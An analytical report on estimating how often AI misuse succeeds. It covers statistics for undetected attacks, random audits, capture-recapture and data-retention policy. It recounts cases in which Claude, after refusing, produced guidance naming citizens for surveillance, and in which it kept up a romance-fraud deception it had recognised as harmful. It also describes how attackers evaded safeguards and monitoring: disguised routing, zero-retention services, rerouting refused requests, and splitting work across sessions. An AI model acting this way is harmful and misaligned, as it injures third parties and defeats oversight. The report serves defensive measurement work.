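In May 2026, a safeguard classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic's staff were concerned enough to investigate. They found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and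 used a zero data retention service to hide the content. When Claude was likely to refuse a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. A test of the new version failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research also went ahead, and Claude helped edit texts about the results.

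The classifier worked on the original request, which is evidence of robustness against that request. The entry was also much more useful than a count of failures would suggest, because it led investigators to a whole platform. But once the platform stopped sending such requests to Claude, Claude's log would contain fewer refusals for a reason unrelated to demand or the model's resistance. The scientists still wanted help, and whether they got it now depended on the competitor's safeguards. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, but does not report what help their models gave. The editing and coding help also shows that a model can refuse the central request and still assist the wider effort.

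In the other case, which Anthropic also discovered in May, a researcher outside the United States was planning experiments on bird flu. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both belonged to the company's weakest class of models and had less strict safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model could have given.

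Anthropic concludes that the safeguards on its frontier models are robust enough to force such researchers onto weaker ones. This is plausible, and if it's right, the safeguards reduced the harm even though the research continued. But Anthropic describes no blocked attempt by this researcher on a stronger model. The researcher may have met refusals there, heard about them from colleagues, or used Sonnet 4 out of habit. Only the first would have left failures in a log. The case is therefore better evidence that weaker models attract misuse than that stronger ones resist it. It also shows the value of examining the logs of all a company's models together, because the stronger models' logs alone might have contained no sign of a project that took thousands of messages.

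### Why no misuse cases on Fable or Mythos?

Anthropic states that only one of the misuse cases in its September collection involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That was a distillation case, presumably Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use, while Mythos is available only to selected organisations. The lack of other cases does not by itself show that Anthropic's strongest models are also its hardest to misuse.

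Independent testing supports this conclusion for Fable. Quartz (2026), citing the company, reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours also found none. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The Amazon bypass showed that narrower jailbreaks existed, but a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Zhipu's retreat is the best evidence from actual attackers, though it is a single case, and the company could easily use other models.

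The absence of cases adds less to this evidence than it appears to, because attackers had little time with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, suspended it for all users on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls, and restored access on July 1. Fable was available for about 65 days, a little under a quarter of the nine months the collection covers.

This could easily produce a zero, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that investigators publish 40 cases from the whole period, that Fable accounted for 10% of use while it was available, and that its safeguards were no better than those of other models. The expected number of Fable cases is 40 × 0.24 × 0.10, or about one, and the chance of finding none is about 38%. If investigators need a month to discover an operation, so that only those begun by the end of July count, the chance rises to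 about 60%. But if Fable accounted for 30% of use and there was no delay, the chance would be only about 5%, and finding no cases would be much stronger evidence that its safeguards were better. Readers need Fable's share of use to distinguish these situations, and Anthropic does not give it alongside the claim.

Another biological case suggests that short exposure doesn't fully explain the lack of cases on Fable. A customer of a covert reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for virus research in about an hour. Opus 5 seems to have come out after Fable, and investigators still found a case on it by the end of August. Fable initially blocked almost all biology queries, and it continued to send sensitive biological research to a weaker model after Anthropic relaxed the rules on August 7, so the same customer would probably have got little help from it. Such broad blocking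 should produce roughly this lack of biological cases, whether or not Fable can distinguish dangerous research from harmless research.

Displacement may have reduced the count further, and Fable's own safeguards cause some of that displacement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, at launch, Fable passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8. At most 5% of sessions included such a switch, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). If Anthropic labels a case by the model that gave the help, an attacker who started on Fable and got an answer from Opus would appear as an Opus case.

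The claim is weaker still for Mythos. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic first showed Mythos to a small group of partners in April and later extended access to several hundred organisations. These organisations had little reason to attack the model, and Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's restrictions. The lack of misuse probably reflects Anthropic's choice of users more than any resistance in the model. Restricting access may prevent harm effectively, but it also means that hardly any attackers can test the model.

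Investigators may also have missed successful attacks on Fable, since a successful attacker would probably be skilled and might send requests that looked like ordinary work. Anthropic is unlikely to have found many cases of serious misuse and left them out, because serious misuse of its most capable public model would be an obvious case to publish.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that Fable is robust, and the red teaming and Zhipu's retreat deserve more weight. Anthropic could make the claim more informative by publishing how many of the accounts it banned had used Fable, how many forbidden requests they sent to it, and how many of those requests Fable itself answered.

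## How can a successful attack be counted if nobody noticed it?

A company can estimate how many successful attacks it has overlooked if it knows how often its monitoring overlooks them:

true successes = recognised successes ÷ detection sensitivity

If monitoring recognises a quarter of successful attacks and investigators know of 20, there were probably about 80. This estimate divides the known successes by monitoring's sensitivity to successful attacks, which may be far lower than its sensitivity to misuse in general. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 attempts, the company recognised about 90% of all misuse but only 20 of the 100 successes. Dividing 20 by 0.9 gives 22 successes, while dividing it by 0.2 gives the correct total of 100. The formula can't help a company that has recognised no successes, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero.

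### Why the recorded success rate is too low

An analyst could calculate an accurate success rate from recognised attempts if the company recognised successes and failures equally often. Otherwise the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are wrong by the ratio of the two sensitivities:

recorded odds = true odds × (sensitivity for successes ÷ sensitivity for failures)

In the example, the company recognises 20% of successes and 91% of failures, so the recorded odds of success are a little over a fifth of the true odds.

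Real records probably err in the same direction, because when a safeguard classifier gives a harmful request a low score, the request reaches the model and no reviewer sees it. A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. Two classifiers built from language models gave more closely correlated scores than one such classifier and a detector that reads the protected model's activations. Combining the two classifiers did modestly better than using one alone, but pairing a classifier with the activation detector let fewer attacks through. A company that checks one text classifier with another should therefore expect both to miss some of the same attacks.

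Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias, which arises when patients with an abnormal test result are more likely to have the definitive examination than patients with a normal one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

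We can correct this figure by assuming that the people who had biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Then about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer (two-thirds), as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans (an eighth). The scan caught about 67 of these 117 cancers, so its sensitivity is only 57%.

In a misuse log, a classifier's flag is like the abnormal scan, and a careful review is like the biopsy. If staff mainly review flagged traffic, they will rarely find successful attacks that the classifier missed, so the classifier will look more sensitive than it is.

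The correction is unreliable when reviewers have found few missed cases. In the cancer example, finding one cancer in the 40 biopsies instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have lowered to 70%. In a study of a blood test for prostate cancer, there were no known cancers among roughly 2,300 men under 60 with very low scores. Another trial biopsied men regardless of score, and its results suggest that well over 100 of the men in the first study had cancer. A company that has found no missed attacks in its low-scoring traffic may have the same problem if it has hardly looked there.

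Companies also lack an equivalent of the biopsy, because a reviewer who reads a conversation may still be unable to tell whether it was misuse. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, warns of a further bias when patients with different test results are given different definitive examinations. This bias can go in either direction, and a company could introduce it by having people judge flagged conversations and a model judge the unflagged ones.

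### Which cases count as successes?

Before counting, an auditor has to decide what went wrong in each case, if anything. In a robustness failure, a safeguard lets through a request it was meant to stop. In a detection failure, the company's monitoring misses the misuse. If a user obtains help that the company has chosen to permit, the case reflects a policy boundary, and the safeguard has worked as intended. Four groups of cases from Anthropic's September 2026 collection show that a single operation can involve more than one of these.

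The clearest robustness failure came from a group of accounts linked to Chinese public and state security. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. The user asked again, and Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the request as forbidden. A count of single requests would include one failed attack and one successful one, but a count of linked attempts would include only the success. Auditors could look for such cases by reading what users did after each refusal. In another of the linked operations, Claude complied across many sessions and nobody intervened, so monitoring also failed, at least for a time. Investigators could not have found that account by searching for refusals,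 because there were none.

The two Iranian surveillance units are harder to classify. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of their surveillance tools, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while collecting people's identities. An audit of only the profiling requests would find an excellent record of refusals, even though the operation got much of the help it wanted. Anthropic's rules forbid surveillance without consent, so the company had not chosen to allow this help. The model should have refused any request whose purpose was plain, as it probably was for a phishing page that collected national identity numbers. But a request to fix a few lines of a browser extension may give no sign of surveillance, and in that case only monitoring the whole account could have exposed the misuse.

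The dating-app fraud was mostly a detection failure. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones, but no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A reviewer could read thousands of the 2.36 million messages one at a time and classify nearly all of them as ordinary role-play. In a small number of sampled exchanges, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and continued the deception anyway, so these were robustness failures as well. Some of them were with people who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The case adds one success or about 2.36 million to a total, depending on whether the auditor counts operations or messages.

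Three of the biological cases are largely borderline under Anthropic's policy. One is the grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system, which a reseller's customer drafted with Opus 5. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work, which was dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons) and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus. In the other two, researchers designed variants of venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic says its classifier let most of this toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The users still evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, so its access controls failed. One researcher also told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports, an instruction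 that account monitoring might have caught.

A company can reduce its count of failures by deciding afterwards that a safeguard was never meant to stop them. To classify an exchange as allowed "by design", an auditor would need a description of the safeguard's scope written before the exchange took place.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the company selects exchanges at random, whether or not its monitoring flagged them, and reviewers examine each one closely. Epidemiologists use the same design to find out how many cases a disease register has missed. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. Staff then reviewed the records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences,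 including 19 that the hospital reports had missed.

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a simple formula for such data. It divides the number of cases found only by the audit by the chance of selection, then adds the number of cases already known. The chance of selection was 200 in 1,029, or 0.194, so the estimate is 19 ÷ 0.194 + 64, or about 162 recurrences. By this estimate, the hospital reports had caught about 40% of them. With a slightly refined formula, Doerfler and colleagues get almost the same total, with a 95% interval of 130 to 204.

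*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for this method. Researchers must draw the sample independently of the existing reports, link the results to individuals, be able to reach nearly everyone they select, and use a test that makes no errors. A misuse audit cannot examine exchanges that the company does not keep, such as those of customers with zero data retention, so its result applies only to the remaining traffic. An error-free test is even harder to achieve, as the dating-app case shows.

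Rarity is another obstacle. About one in six of the Atlanta patients had a recurrence, but successful misuse may occur in only one exchange in many thousands. Suppose a company handles ten million exchanges in a month and 200 of them are undetected successes. Auditors who reviewed 10,000 random exchanges would find 0.2 of these on average, and would have an 82% chance of finding none.

If reviewers found no successes in the sample, there could still be many more successes than the actual 200. With 3,000 undetected successes, the sample would contain three on average, but there would be a 5% chance that it contained none. Finding none therefore rules out only totals above about 3,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers would have to check 150,000 exchanges to expect to find even three of the 200.

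Reviewers' mistakes could also distort the result. If reviewers wrongly classify one harmless exchange in 1,000 as successful misuse, 10,000 checks will produce about ten false positives, far more than the expected 0.2 real successes. Each apparent success needs a second, more thorough check before anyone uses it to estimate the number across all traffic.

A model can do much of the reading, which makes it practical to check larger samples. In *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by subject, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The researchers compared each group's average rating with the share that safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but differed widely for some groups. The classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group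 about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

These gaps show where the classifiers were weak, but not how often misuse succeeded. Claude may have refused some of the unflagged requests, and the comparison left out some of Anthropic's other classifiers. The researchers also treated the model's ratings as correct, so they would have missed any misuse that both the model and the classifiers failed to recognize.

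### Audits weighted towards suspicious traffic

Reviewers can find more successes by focusing on traffic that already looks suspicious. Suppose a first-stage monitor escalates 5.5% of the ten million exchanges, the same share as in Anthropic's trial, and the escalated exchanges contain 180 of the 200 undetected successes. The table shows what 10,000 checks would find in different parts of the traffic.

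| Traffic checked | Exchanges | Undetected successes | Expected finds | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Escalated | 550,000 | 180 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Not escalated | 9,450,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 98% |

Checking only escalated traffic makes each review about 16 times as productive. Reviewers check one in 55 of these exchanges, so finding three successful attacks would suggest about 165 undetected ones there.

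However, the company does not know that 90% of the successes are in the escalated traffic. That figure is the first-stage monitor's sensitivity to successful attacks, which is part of what the audit is supposed to measure. If attackers have learned to avoid the monitor and only 40 of the 200 successes are in the escalated traffic, 10,000 checks there would find only 0.7 on average, so the audit would look more reassuring even though the monitor had become worse.

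The company should therefore use some of its checks on the rest of the traffic, although they will seldom find anything. Even if all 10,000 checks went there and found nothing, that traffic could still contain about 2,800 successes. A weighted audit can give a good estimate of how many attacks get past the later checks, but very little information about attacks that never looked suspicious.

### Planted attacks

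A company can measure its detection sensitivity more directly with attacks whose outcome it knows. Testers send working attacks through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the staff who review flagged traffic, and count how many the monitoring detects. If the monitoring detects 35 of 50, its sensitivity to these attacks is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. A company that knows of 20 real successes would estimate a total of about 29, or between 25 and 36.

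That range allows only for chance in the test. The calculation also assumes that the monitoring detects real successes as often as planted ones, which is doubtful. Testers can plant only the kinds of attack they know about, and the company has probably designed its monitoring with the same kinds in mind. If the monitoring detects 70% of planted successes but only 20% of real ones, the true total is 100. It could also detect real successes more often than planted ones, because a tester's account may lack the suspicious payments or connections that would expose a criminal's account.

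Planted attacks also need to imitate whole operations. Fifty separate requests would not show whether the company would notice something like the dating-app studio, or the weapons developers in Yemen, who split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed their aim. A realistic campaign might take testers weeks, so a company could run only a few, and its estimate of sensitivity to them would be very uncertain. Running a monitor over recordings of red-team attacks, as researchers did with the cyber monitor that reads activations, takes less work but does not test whether staff would recognise the misuse after a flag.

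### Comparing two ways of detecting misuse

A company with two separate ways of finding abusive accounts can use the overlap between them to estimate how many accounts both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch on one visit and see what proportion of the next catch already has a mark.

In an invented example, a classifier identifies 60 abusive accounts in a month and reports from outsiders identify 40. Twelve accounts are on both lists. The classifier therefore found 12 of the 40 reported accounts, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all abusive accounts, the total is

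60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different accounts, so about 112 remain undetected. Because only 12 accounts appear on both lists, the estimate has a standard error of about 40 accounts from chance alone.

The method also assumes that being on one list makes an account no more or less likely to be on the other. Careless attackers break this assumption because they are easy to find by any method. Suppose there are 400 abusive accounts, 100 of them careless and 300 careful. The classifier finds 45% of the careless accounts and 5% of the careful ones, or 45 + 15 = 60. Outsiders report 25% of the careless accounts and 5% of the careful ones, or 25 + 15 = 40. On average, about 11 careless accounts and one careful account will be on both lists. The company sees the same 60, 40 and 12 as before and estimates 200 accounts, half the true number.

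*On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of dependence is common in public health data and makes the estimate too low. The error is larger if neither method can detect some of the attackers' accounts. Another 1,000 such accounts would not change any of the three numbers, so the estimate would still be 200.

Bans can cause the opposite error. If the company bans every account its classifier finds, outsiders have less time to notice and report those accounts. Suppose outsiders therefore miss six of the 12 accounts that were on both lists. Their list shrinks to 34 and the overlap to six, so the estimate rises to 60 × 34 ÷ 6 = 340, although the number of attackers has not changed. Using a random audit as one of the two methods avoids both kinds of dependence, because chance alone determines which accounts it samples. The audit still requires reviewers who can recognise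 careful attackers.

Tips from outside are a promising second source because they do not depend on Anthropic's classifiers. Such tips revealed two of the nine influence operations in its collection. But outsiders are more likely to notice operations that publish something than, for example, weapons research done in private. The cases also do not allow a capture-recapture estimate, which relies on the overlap between what two sources find. Both tips led to operations that Anthropic had not yet identified, so the overlap is zero, and the company does not report how many other tips concerned accounts it had already found.

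### Searching the records again

A company can also search its stored exchanges again with better classifiers or new information about who was behind them. This can reveal patterns that reviewing exchanges one at a time would miss. With *Clio*, for example, Anthropic found many accounts generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse. Because *Clio* finds patterns across many conversations, it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

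Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Because Anthropic selected the activity by institution, the search could find work that its biological classifier was never designed to flag, but it would miss researchers who had hidden where they worked.

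Most of the 35 projects were harmless, and Anthropic does not report how many of the others it already knew about or how many received forbidden help, so the figure is not an estimate of undetected successes. With those numbers, an analyst could at least calculate what share of the concerning projects the company's routine monitoring had caught. Multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly total, because many research projects last longer than a month and would appear in several sweeps.

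The company cannot run even a much better classifier on past exchanges it never stored, such as those the life scientists' platform sent through the zero data retention service.

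## What may a company keep and read?

Auditors can examine only the text that a company has kept, and companies delete most of it within weeks. OpenAI normally keeps abuse monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Consumer chats can last much longer, but users can delete them. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the company removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days and automatically deletes temporary chats within the same period. It may keep data for longer if it bans an account or a piece of content for breaking its rules. Under an older Anthropic policy, *Data input controls and audit*, the company kept business customers' prompts for 90 days if the prompts might have broken its rules.

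People read very little of what the companies store. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, no employee has access to the conversations the company keeps from its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in certain cases, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each reading.

Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, the original form of which is now called Legacy ZDR in Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic and OpenAI still keep some data under this arrangement. Anthropic may keep content to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for staff to review. Mistral, a French developer, describes a similar offer in *Zero data retention*.

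For most exchanges under ZDR, the company has a classifier score but no text, so it can count the requests that the classifier marked but can't check whether the classifier was right.

### The dispute of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require that conversations with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability be stored for 30 days. Little changed for most users, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention had to give it up when using these models, or stay with older ones. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, including the latest additions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on November 9.

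Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Others run espionage or extortion campaigns that a classifier cannot recognise from a single request.

This argument is stronger for the campaigns than for the repeated prompts. If a classifier flags most variations of a prompt, the company can notice the attack by counting flags per account, even under ZDR, because it still keeps classifier results. But if every request in a campaign looks harmless, all the scores are low and the company needs the text to connect the requests.

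The rule worried customers who had chosen a cloud service to keep control of their data. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had signalled that retention would become standard for such models. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but still considered it essential.

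OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, accepts that the most serious risks may show only across several interactions, but proposes a different solution called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's software looks for patterns in a customer's related interactions. The text stays either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

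OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the text even after a flag. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that the system should catch, for example, someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers.

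On September 1 Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's software monitors a rolling window of traffic, but customers can keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. The software sends flags to the customer's staff, who investigate them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important to the world economy.

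These customers had good reasons to object to the June rule. They handle privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports, and strict rules often govern who may see such material. If a model company stores it, the customers may have to notify their own clients and change contracts. Thieves can also steal a month of stored prompts, and governments can demand them, but neither can obtain prompts the company has deleted.

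Customers may also be better than Anthropic at judging whether flagged activity is misuse. A bank's security team can ask whether an employee had permission to probe the bank's network, but a reviewer at Anthropic sees only the transcript and might mistake an authorised test for an attack.

### Where the two systems stand

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS entered public beta on November 23. When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer, whose security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses and that Anthropic's staff cannot review the conversations.

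Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on its Fable models. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, this offer runs until December 31. For up to four months, some of Anthropic's largest customers have therefore been exempt from data retention that the company called essential. Its real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but could miss a campaign of harmless-looking requests.

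OpenAI planned to begin rolling out PSP and to publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now refers to the white paper and lists ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage. Another option, Private Retention, keeps encrypted text on OpenAI's servers and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for some models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this "Safety Retention", staff may read text that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which would give a customer who is misusing the models time to move to another provider.

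| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic's strongest models, standard | Anthropic or a cloud provider, 30 days | Approved reviewers at the company that stores it |
| Original ZDR | Nowhere, with a few exceptions | Nobody, in most cases |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer |
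| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| EFS with customer storage and fully automated review | The customer | The customer |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia contrasts Anthropic's and OpenAI's original positions. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

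Review by the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief uses its access key, but badly when the customer is the attacker. The platform that hid life scientists' requests behind a zero-retention service would have been unlikely to report itself. PSP handles this case somewhat better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert whether or not the customer cooperates. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to customers they have approved. This should exclude many attackers, but it did not stop that platform from using someone else's zero-retention access.

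Customers have to trust the companies too. The monitoring software has to decrypt and read encrypted text to find a pattern in it, so customers' privacy depends on what that software can do and where it sends its results. Gogia considers such a system entirely feasible but hard to verify.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes technical guarantees, including confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate data while a program is using it, so that even the machine's operator cannot see it. Remote attestation is a cryptographic check of which program is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A customer could use these tools to check that only the agreed program reads its text, but not that the program recognises misuse, which is what matters for an estimate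 of robustness.

### Reading conversations in bulk

Companies can also learn from conversations that no employee reads. Anthropic's *Clio*, the 2024 system that helped investigators find coordinated accounts, does this by describing large groups of conversations:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features such as the language and a short summary of what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
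2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few different users. A model then checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Related groups are combined under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

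Anthropic's researchers tested the privacy protections by having Claude rate how much private information remained after different stages. The amount fell with each stage, leaving very little in the final descriptions. This is good evidence that the protections work for obvious details such as names and addresses. However, a model both removed the details and graded the result, so it could miss a clue such as an unusual combination of job and town both times.

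The researchers also tested *Clio* on artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. That result concerns common subjects, so an attack by a handful of people would barely affect the score.

The minimum group size protects a lone user with a rare illness, and it protects a lone attacker in the same way. Suppose the system discards any group with fewer than 100 users, and five people are using a new jailbreak. If their summaries form a separate group, the system removes it. If the summaries fall into a group of 2,000 ordinary programming conversations, the description will be about programming. Even if a model gives the five conversations the highest rating for concern, 5, and all the others a 1, the group's average is only 1.01. (The threshold and the ratings are invented.)

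Aggregation also hides the result of each request. A group called "requests for help with malware" may contain refusals, useful answers and lessons for security students. To calculate a success rate, an analyst would need the outcome of each conversation. Anthropic could have a model extract the outcome as another feature, but nobody could check the model's judgement against the text without giving up some of the privacy that aggregation provides.

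Later systems make different compromises. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation gives users less privacy because it links the summaries to accounts. *Urania*, which Google researchers described in 2025, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designers choose the number ε. A record may be a single conversation or everything one user wrote.

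The guarantee limits what such a system can reveal about rare attacks. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so if there is a 1% chance that the output mentions a certain attack when no record of it exists, the chance is at most about 2.7% when there is exactly one. Better summaries cannot overcome this limit, because the guarantee is meant to hide the presence of any single record. The system may well detect a campaign of a thousand records, however.

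### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most misuse logs from European users, because prompts often contain personal data about the user or other people. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, but a company must have a specific purpose for the data, collect no more than that purpose requires, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

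A company can make a good case for keeping a month of traffic to detect misuse campaigns. It would be harder to justify keeping everybody's conversations for ten years in case a better classifier might find something in them. A small random sample, kept for a fixed period with names removed, would be easier to defend than a huge archive of flagged requests, and more useful for measuring how well the company detects misuse.

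The company also needs a legal basis. For security monitoring this is often its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. Users can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can also ask for erasure, with exceptions. OpenAI's policy for Europe lists both rights and states that the company monitors content to prevent misuse.

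The GDPR sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions and several other subjects, all of which people discuss with chatbots. It also restricts data about criminal offences. A reviewer's note that a named person attempted fraud may fall under that restriction, so even the labels that make a log useful for research can be legally sensitive.

For business customers, the law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its own API, while Amazon and Google have that role on the cloud services they operate. A processor may generally use the data only as the customer instructs. To combine many customers' prompts for a study of jailbreaks, it needs terms that allow this or its own legal basis. The Next Web describes retention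 by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the additional rules for health and financial records.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, which is a reason to use aggregated results. A log with names replaced by codes is not anonymous if someone can still work out who wrote the messages. But the GDPR makes allowances for scientific research, including longer storage, if suitable safeguards are in place. It does not forbid companies from letting vetted researchers examine a protected sample, so the law alone does not explain why outsiders have so little access.

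### How the limits distort the evidence

Privacy rules remove some groups of customers from the log entirely, and so from any random audit. Suppose a company handles ten million exchanges a month, three million of them under ZDR, and an audit finds about 20 undetected successes per million in the rest. That makes 140. If the rate under ZDR is the same, the total is 200. If it is five times as high, the total is 440. (All of these numbers are invented.)

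It is hard to say whether the customers missing from the logs account for more or less misuse than the rest. Banks and hospitals with approved accounts probably attempt less misuse than anonymous users do, but an attacker who knows about zero data retention has a good reason to seek access through a customer that has it.

Cloud services divide the logs further. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon keeps the retained text and does not share it with the models' developers. If an attacker uses Claude partly through Anthropic and partly through Bedrock, each company may therefore hold only part of the record. Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models, but it keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1. Reviewers can find false alarms in either set of logs, but they need the complete set to find attacks that the classifier missed.

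Deletion also removes the beginning of long campaigns. If investigators open an inquiry on day 90 of a campaign that no system has flagged, a 30-day log contains only days 61 to 90. For example, an attacker might make 3,000 failed attempts in the first 60 days, then find a jailbreak and succeed in 90 of 100 attempts in the last 30 days. The success rate in the surviving log would be 90%, compared with about 3% for the whole campaign. The jailbreak would also seem to have taken little effort to find, because the earlier failures had been deleted.

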